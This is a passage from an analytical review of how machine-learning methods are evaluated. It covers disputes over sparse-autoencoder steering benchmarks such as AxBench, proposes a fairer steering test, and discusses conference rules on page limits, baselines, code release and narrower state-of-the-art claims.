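Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But at layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before they filtered anything out. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and they also averaged the ratings in a different order. Suppose one of two fluent answers mentions the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but omits the concept. AxBench scores each answer separately and gives both 0. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the answers, which gives 1, 1 and 2, and then take the harmonic mean, which is 1.2. Their order never produces a lower score than AxBench's and often produces a higher one.

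Each concept in this test comes with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the SAE scores. The filtered SAE scores cover only the remaining concepts, while the LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores cover all 500. This is a problem because the remaining concepts may be easier for every method.

The table does support comparing its second and third rows, which use the same judge and averaging method. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. In a separate test that counted concept-related words, filtering out features at random produced no significant gain. The output score therefore seems to identify features that steer better.

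The output score may not be the best way to choose features. Wang and colleagues select features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and report steering scores 52.52% higher on average than with the output score. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could account for some of that gain. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) covers several steering methods and tasks, and finds that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour, much as SAE-A did, is also suboptimal.

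### The case for better labels

In the most direct reply, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench tested the descriptions on Neuronpedia as much as it tested the SAEs. If a feature steers towards baseball but its description mentions something else, the judge will give it a zero even though it steers correctly.

They built new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag, but not in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs. They chose a steering strength for each pair by cross-validation, using 20 instructions and 20 strengths.

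On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their own averages without tabulating them. AxBench's SAE scores for that model were 0.191 and 0.140, so the chosen features scored roughly three or four times as high, though still below prompting.

Their best evidence is a control in which they ran 100 random features, with the official Neuronpedia labels, through the same test. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, whereas the scores in Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun had been well above AxBench's. The improvement therefore can't come only from a more generous judge or a better search for the right steering strength. They also clamped their features, and clamping had lowered the SAE's scores in AxBench.

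A more serious worry is that the new labels may describe easier concepts. A judge can recognise "baseball" more easily than "statements about the nature and condition of entities", which is one of AxBench's concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that their features nearly matched prompting on the same labels in the rating for whether the concept was present, whereas the Neuronpedia features had been well behind. Easier concepts should have helped both methods, so they don't fully explain why the gap narrowed.

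They also tuned the pipeline by hand, holding out one of the two layers and four of the forums to test it on. But the pipeline did not carry over to another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well using its public SAEs.

The two replies differ on what AxBench got wrong. Arad and colleagues attribute most of the problem to features with little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their pipeline and lost only a little performance, which suggests that the labels were the problem.

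### Whether supervised selection changes the method

SAEs are appealing partly because they find their directions without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen keep those directions but use human labels to decide which direction represents each concept. Their method is therefore supervised, and it can choose only from a fixed set of about 131,000 directions.

This is legitimate, since AxBench's other methods also had labelled examples. But it makes DiffMean the most important rival, because DiffMean needs only the same tagged posts. It would steer with the average activation on posts tagged "baseball" minus the average on the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run this baseline. If DiffMean did as well from the same tags, the improvement would be due to the labels, and the SAE would have added nothing to steering.

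The pipeline also selects the concepts. AxBench gave each method a concept and tested how well it steered the model toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best-matching pairs of feature and tag, so they never tested a tag that had no good feature. Their result is good evidence that a correctly labelled feature often steers as its label suggests, but much weaker evidence that someone who names a concept in advance will find a feature for it. This limitation may matter less to researchers who want to understand a model, but people who want to control one need features for the concepts they choose.

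### Whether each side got equal tuning

Jørgensen and Hansen say that they set a separate strength for each feature, while AxBench used a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength separately for every method and concept. The real difference is the number of answers generated. AxBench generated 140 per concept (14 strengths on ten instructions), and Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 per pair.

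The effort matters because some features are harder to steer than others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that an SAE's weights partly predict how much strength a feature needs. In deep layers, the required strength exceeded the range they could test, so a benchmark with a limited range could record a feature as useless because it steered the feature too weakly.

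The other methods can improve with more tuning too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a LoRA for each AxBench concept on Gemma-2-2B, using the steering score to search over four learning rates, and reached 0.914. AxBench's LoRA had scored about 0.64 on that model with the same judge and judging prompts. The two LoRAs differ in more than their tuning, and Jørgensen and Hansen used the 9B model, where the gain could be smaller. Even so, a method that matches AxBench's LoRA may be matching a weak version of LoRA.

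Four members of the AxBench team have also improved the supervised methods. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between prompting and other steering methods to how those methods are trained. Their new training objective rewards the model for preferring the steered answer to the ordinary one, or the reverse when the goal is to suppress the concept. They report that it beats the older objective on four Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and narrows the gap with prompting. They used it to train steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT, all rivals of the SAE, so the paper leaves open whether better-chosen features would improve the SAE's results.

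The replies thus compare a newly improved SAE with its rivals' scores from January 2025. This means they test LoRA below its best, which is the same objection critics make to AxBench's treatment of SAEs.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A fair test would fix the concepts before anyone looks at the features. The concepts could come from Stack Exchange tags that neither side has used. Every concept would stay in the average, including those for which the SAE has no good feature. Each side would also state in advance how it will choose features or train weights, because there is no agreed best way to select SAE features.

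The test would then have two rounds. In the first, methods get only the name of the concept. An SAE can use its automatic descriptions and the output score, and prompting can use the name. LoRA and DiffMean could also take part, using examples that a language model writes from the name, provided the SAE can use the same examples. In the second round, every method gets the same 144 human-labelled examples.

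Tuning effort needs to be measured the same way for every method, and a reasonable measure is the number of answers a method is allowed to generate and have judged. The table shows how each method could use 200 answers per concept.

| Method | One way to spend 200 tuning answers |
|---|---|
| SAE | 4 features × 10 strengths × 5 instructions |
| DiffMean | 4 layers × 10 strengths × 5 instructions |
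| LoRA | 4 learning rates × 10 strengths × 5 instructions |
| Prompting | 40 prompts × 5 instructions |
| Random direction | 4 directions × 10 strengths × 5 instructions |

The random direction is a trivial baseline that shows how much a method can gain just by trying 40 settings and keeping the best. Computing time should appear in a separate column. Training a LoRA for every concept takes a lot of it, while an SAE takes a great deal once and very little for each further concept.

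Every method would be tested on the same new instructions, and the same judge would score each answer before any averaging. People should also read a sample of the answers, because Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge seemed wrong. For example, a feature labelled "spain" made the model write in Spanish but still got a zero for the concept. The whole test should also run on at least one model outside the Gemma family, given the failure on Llama.

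Five hundred concepts should be enough to detect an average difference of 0.05 between two methods. When *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compared LoRA with another method on that many concepts, the uncertainty in the average difference was about 0.025 either way.

The most important comparison in the second round is between the SAE and DiffMean. If the SAE clearly beat DiffMean, its directions would be better than those a researcher can get by subtracting two averages. In the first round, if the SAE came close to a freshly tuned LoRA, that would fully support Arad and colleagues' claim, because the SAE would have done so without any labels.

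## Conference rules on length, code and missing comparisons

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, limit the length of a paper's main text but not its appendix. A steering test with five methods and hundreds of concepts produces more results than fit in the main text, so lack of space is a plausible reason for leaving a rival out of a table. Authors can put further results in the appendix, although reviewers don't have to read it.

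### What a page limit restricts

NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages for the main text, including tables and figures, and a tenth after acceptance. ICML (2026) allows eight pages, and a ninth after acceptance. Neither conference counts references or appendices toward the limit.

Suppose an author compares her method with 10 baselines, using 5 metrics and 4 datasets. The baselines fill 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 table cells, and each further baseline adds 20. If each dataset has its own block in the table, a new baseline adds four lines, one per block. A page holds roughly 50 lines, so this is less than a tenth of a page. If the table is in an appendix, the added lines don't count toward the page limit.

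Running the baseline can take far more work, and moving the results to an appendix doesn't reduce it. In the NICE experiments, DiCE averaged 34 minutes per decision on random forests. At that rate, explaining 200 decisions on each of four datasets would take 19 days of processor time, and trying ten settings on that many decisions would take about six months. The author may also have to write the code, adapt it to her models and check it against published scores.

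Lack of space can therefore explain why a rival method is missing from the main table, but not why it is missing from the whole paper. An author who gives lack of space as the reason for omitting a method she never ran was probably short of time or computing power. Either can be a good reason, and stating it would help readers, because a method that was too slow to test may also be too slow for them to use.

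Reviewers may skip appendices. NeurIPS invites reviewers to read supplementary material but doesn't require it. ICML's *LLM Policy* requires them to read the whole main text but not the appendices, and ICML warns authors to put anything critical in the main text. A reviewer who read only the main text of the NDT-LIME paper, for example, would have missed the method's fall to twelfth place on the Ames Housing data. Authors can prevent this with a sentence in the main text that names the strongest rivals in the appendix and gives their scores.

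### Missing and very recent rivals

ICML (2026) acknowledges in its reviewer instructions that authors often don't need to cite all related work. If a paper misses something relevant, reviewers should consider whether including it would change the conclusions. A missing rival method can overturn a claim to have the best method available, but not a claim to have improved on LIME. Reviewers usually have to guess the effect, because nobody has run the missing method in the new setting.

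NeurIPS also generally won't reject a 2026 submission because of a comparison with work that appeared online after 1 March 2026. This is fair, because authors can't restart their experiments whenever a new paper appears. They should still cite and discuss such work, and compare against it experimentally where feasible. But the rule covers only acceptance. A method released in April may still be better, so authors who rely on the exemption shouldn't claim that their method beats everything published.

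Reviewers can ask for another baseline. NeurIPS lets authors reply with new results, in up to 10,000 characters per review. They can't submit a revised paper at that stage, and the decision rests on the original submission. Authors will probably tune a baseline they add at this point less than one they planned from the start.

Careful readers can disagree about whether a paper has the right baselines. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) for new methods that learn from labelled examples. Two of the three readers judged each of the 121 papers they assessed, and the third joined in when those two disagreed. They concluded that 55% of the papers reported a state-of-the-art baseline and only 9% reported an uninformed baseline, equivalent to guessing.

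They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question about the paper | Senior reader and junior reader 1 | Senior reader and junior reader 2 | The two junior readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report a state-of-the-art baseline? | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Does it report an uninformed baseline? | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
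| Does it report confidence intervals? | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Király and colleagues excluded two further papers from the 121 because the readers disagreed so much about them. For each paper, one reader found a state-of-the-art baseline, another found only a reasonable alternative, and the third found neither. Some of the disagreement may reflect these readers' habits, since one pair also agreed poorly about uninformed baselines, which should be easier to recognise. Király and colleagues add that some readers credited widely accepted baselines even when a paper didn't identify them as state of the art.

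Only three of the 55 papers that lacked a state-of-the-art baseline explained why. A short list of exclusions like the one in the NICE paper would give reviewers something specific to check and would fit in an appendix.

### Requiring authors to release code

NeurIPS and ICML encourage authors to submit code but don't require it, and Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report the same policy at ICLR. ICML also considers whether code is available when deciding which papers to accept. At NeurIPS, authors fill in a checklist on reproducibility and other matters. In recent years, the checklist's guidance has stated that papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code", but it has also asked for scripts that reproduce the baselines as well as the new method. The baseline scripts are especially useful because an outsider needs them to find a bug or a bad setting in a rival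 method.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also measured how many accepted papers have public code. They used a small language model to find each paper's repository and inspect the files. The table gives percentages of the papers they downloaded, calculated from their counts. CVPR and ICCV are computer-vision conferences. The earlier figures are for 2024, except ICCV's, which are for 2023 because it didn't meet in 2024.

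| Conference | Training or test code, earlier | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, earlier | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |
| ICML | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| ICLR | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |

The study describes a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences in the share of papers with training or test code. Its counts show a marked decline only at ICCV, and almost no change at ICML and ICLR. The share with training code did fall at all five. The researchers tuned the language model's instructions on 100 papers but couldn't estimate its error rate on the rest, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

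Papers with code also had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Releasing code may not be the cause, but it could easily attract citations to an explanation method, because other authors can then use the method as a baseline and will cite it each time.

A conference could require code from everyone. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that VLDB, a database conference, already does. A general rule would ensure that new methods come with code others can run, so authors could no longer use missing code as an excuse for leaving those methods out of comparisons. It would also reduce the harm done when high scores that nobody can check block the publication of later methods that fail to match them.

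The main objection is that the rule would penalise authors who cannot release their code because a company or licence forbids it, or because the work involves private data or a security risk. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if a paper explains a method well enough for others to rebuild it, secrecy gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. That is too harsh on a company that publishes a useful finding about a model only it can access. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't propose a mandate themselves, because they doubt that conferences would impose one.

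An explanation method is often separate from the model it explains, so a bank could release its explanation code and demonstrate it on public data without releasing its credit model. This wouldn't work for a sparse autoencoder trained on a closed model, because outsiders can't obtain the activations it needs. A fair rule would therefore need exemptions. The security conference ASIACCS, for example, requires code but accepts a valid reason for not providing it. Exempt authors could still answer questions from people rebuilding their method. In Raff's reimplementation study, his success rate rose from 63.5% to 85% when the original authors helped.

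Requiring code with new papers would not help with older rival methods, and released code doesn't always match the paper. Reviewers also can't be expected to examine a program that took months to write. Some researchers go further and refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. This puts pressure on authors to release it, but leaves comparison sets incomplete until they do.

### Checking results without the full code

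Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers check some of a paper's results directly, even if its authors don't release their full code. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, which record settings, training progress and final scores, and reviewers would compare these with the paper. In a later stage, authors would also submit their method's outputs and the program that scores them, and a reviewer would rerun the scoring. The conference would publish a rating showing whether the results were consistent with the paper. Authors who couldn't provide the material would have to explain why.

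The extra work looks manageable. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about 5 minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. The check would catch copying errors and some bugs in the scoring. It wouldn't catch forged output files, and a badly tuned copy of LIME would pass, because the author's program did produce its low score. Logs could help reviewers spot poor tuning if they covered the baselines and showed how many settings the author tried for each method.

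Faithfulness metrics would be harder to check than a classifier's accuracy. A reviewer can check accuracy with only the predictions and the correct labels, but to check a deletion score she has to run the model again on every altered image, so she would need access to the model. Tests with planted answers are easier to check. For BA-Shapes, she needs only the importance of each edge and a list of the edges that belong to houses.

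An independent organisation could run the experiments instead. Authors would upload their code, model and data to a secure server, which would produce a report, and a language model would check for tricks such as hard-coded scores. This would suit authors who can't publish their code. If the server also let later researchers submit new inputs, they could use a private method as a baseline without seeing how it worked. But Hicsonmez and colleagues think such a server is unlikely soon because it would be expensive to build, secure and maintain.

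### Narrower claims

Changing what authors claim would take much less work. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that "state of the art" implies more than the best average score, and proposes three tests of whether one method leads another, each using only the scores already in the table.

- **Effect size.** The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead across datasets, should be above 0.2.
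- **Win rate.** The leading method should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- **Breakdown point.** Reversing the lead should require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails any of the three. Oh examined ten public benchmarks, mostly comparing the top 20 models on each, and the share of fragile leads ranged from 39% to 75%. It was above half on six benchmarks and below half on the other four. Across all 1,702 comparisons the share was 52%, so Oh's headline claim that more than half are fragile is only narrowly true. On a benchmark for time-series forecasting, switching from absolute to squared errors raised the share from 62% to 75%, with the same models and datasets. None of the ten benchmarks compares explanation methods.

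The 2023 scores for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, given in the section on graph explainers, show how the tests work. PGExplainer leads by an average of 0.063 across the six datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.252, so the effect size is 0.25. It wins on four datasets, or 67%. Without MUTAG, its best dataset, the lead shrinks to 0.007 but stays positive, and reversing it requires removing two of the six datasets, or 33%. PGExplainer passes all three tests, even though its scores include the suspicious 0.133 on BA-2motifs. The tests can't detect faulty or missing baselines.

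Oh recommends more exact wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the win rate and effect size. This requires no new experiments, and reviewers can check it against the table. Authors who do this may lose out to those who claim more, so Oh wants conferences to set the standard for everyone. Oh concedes that readers may still take "ranks first" to mean that a method is better in general.

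Oh's advice that reviewers should think twice before asking for more baselines is harder to accept without qualification. Routine requests can waste months, but reviewers should ask for a missing baseline when they can name it and say which claim it could weaken. For example, adding a single attention-pooled probe removed more than half of the wins for sparse autoencoders over last-token baselines.

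Koriche and Bounia (2026) make a suitably narrow claim in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. Their method looks for a small set of features that largely determines a model's decisions. They compare it with only one rival, a greedy procedure that adds one feature at a time and is inspired by earlier work. They don't attribute this to lack of space or missing code. Their abstract claims only that the method outperforms "a greedy baseline" as the explanations get larger. By contrast, the CounterFlowNet paper claims state-of-the-art sparsity and closeness without testing NICE.

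On nine real datasets, Koriche and Bounia's method found the best possible set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy procedure. They measured error as the chance that two inputs get different decisions despite agreeing on the chosen features. Their method's error was never more than 0.004 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.018 for the greedy procedure. Because they know the lowest possible error, a missing rival could have lowered their method's error by at most 0.004.

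A missing rival could still be much faster. With five features in the explanation, their method took between 4 and 41 minutes on the datasets in their main table, while the greedy procedure took a fraction of a second. They also found the best possible sets by exact calculation, which was feasible because no dataset had more than 20 yes-or-no features, or about a million possible inputs. The main text doesn't give the running time of that calculation. If it was faster than their method, someone with a dataset of this size has little reason to use their method.
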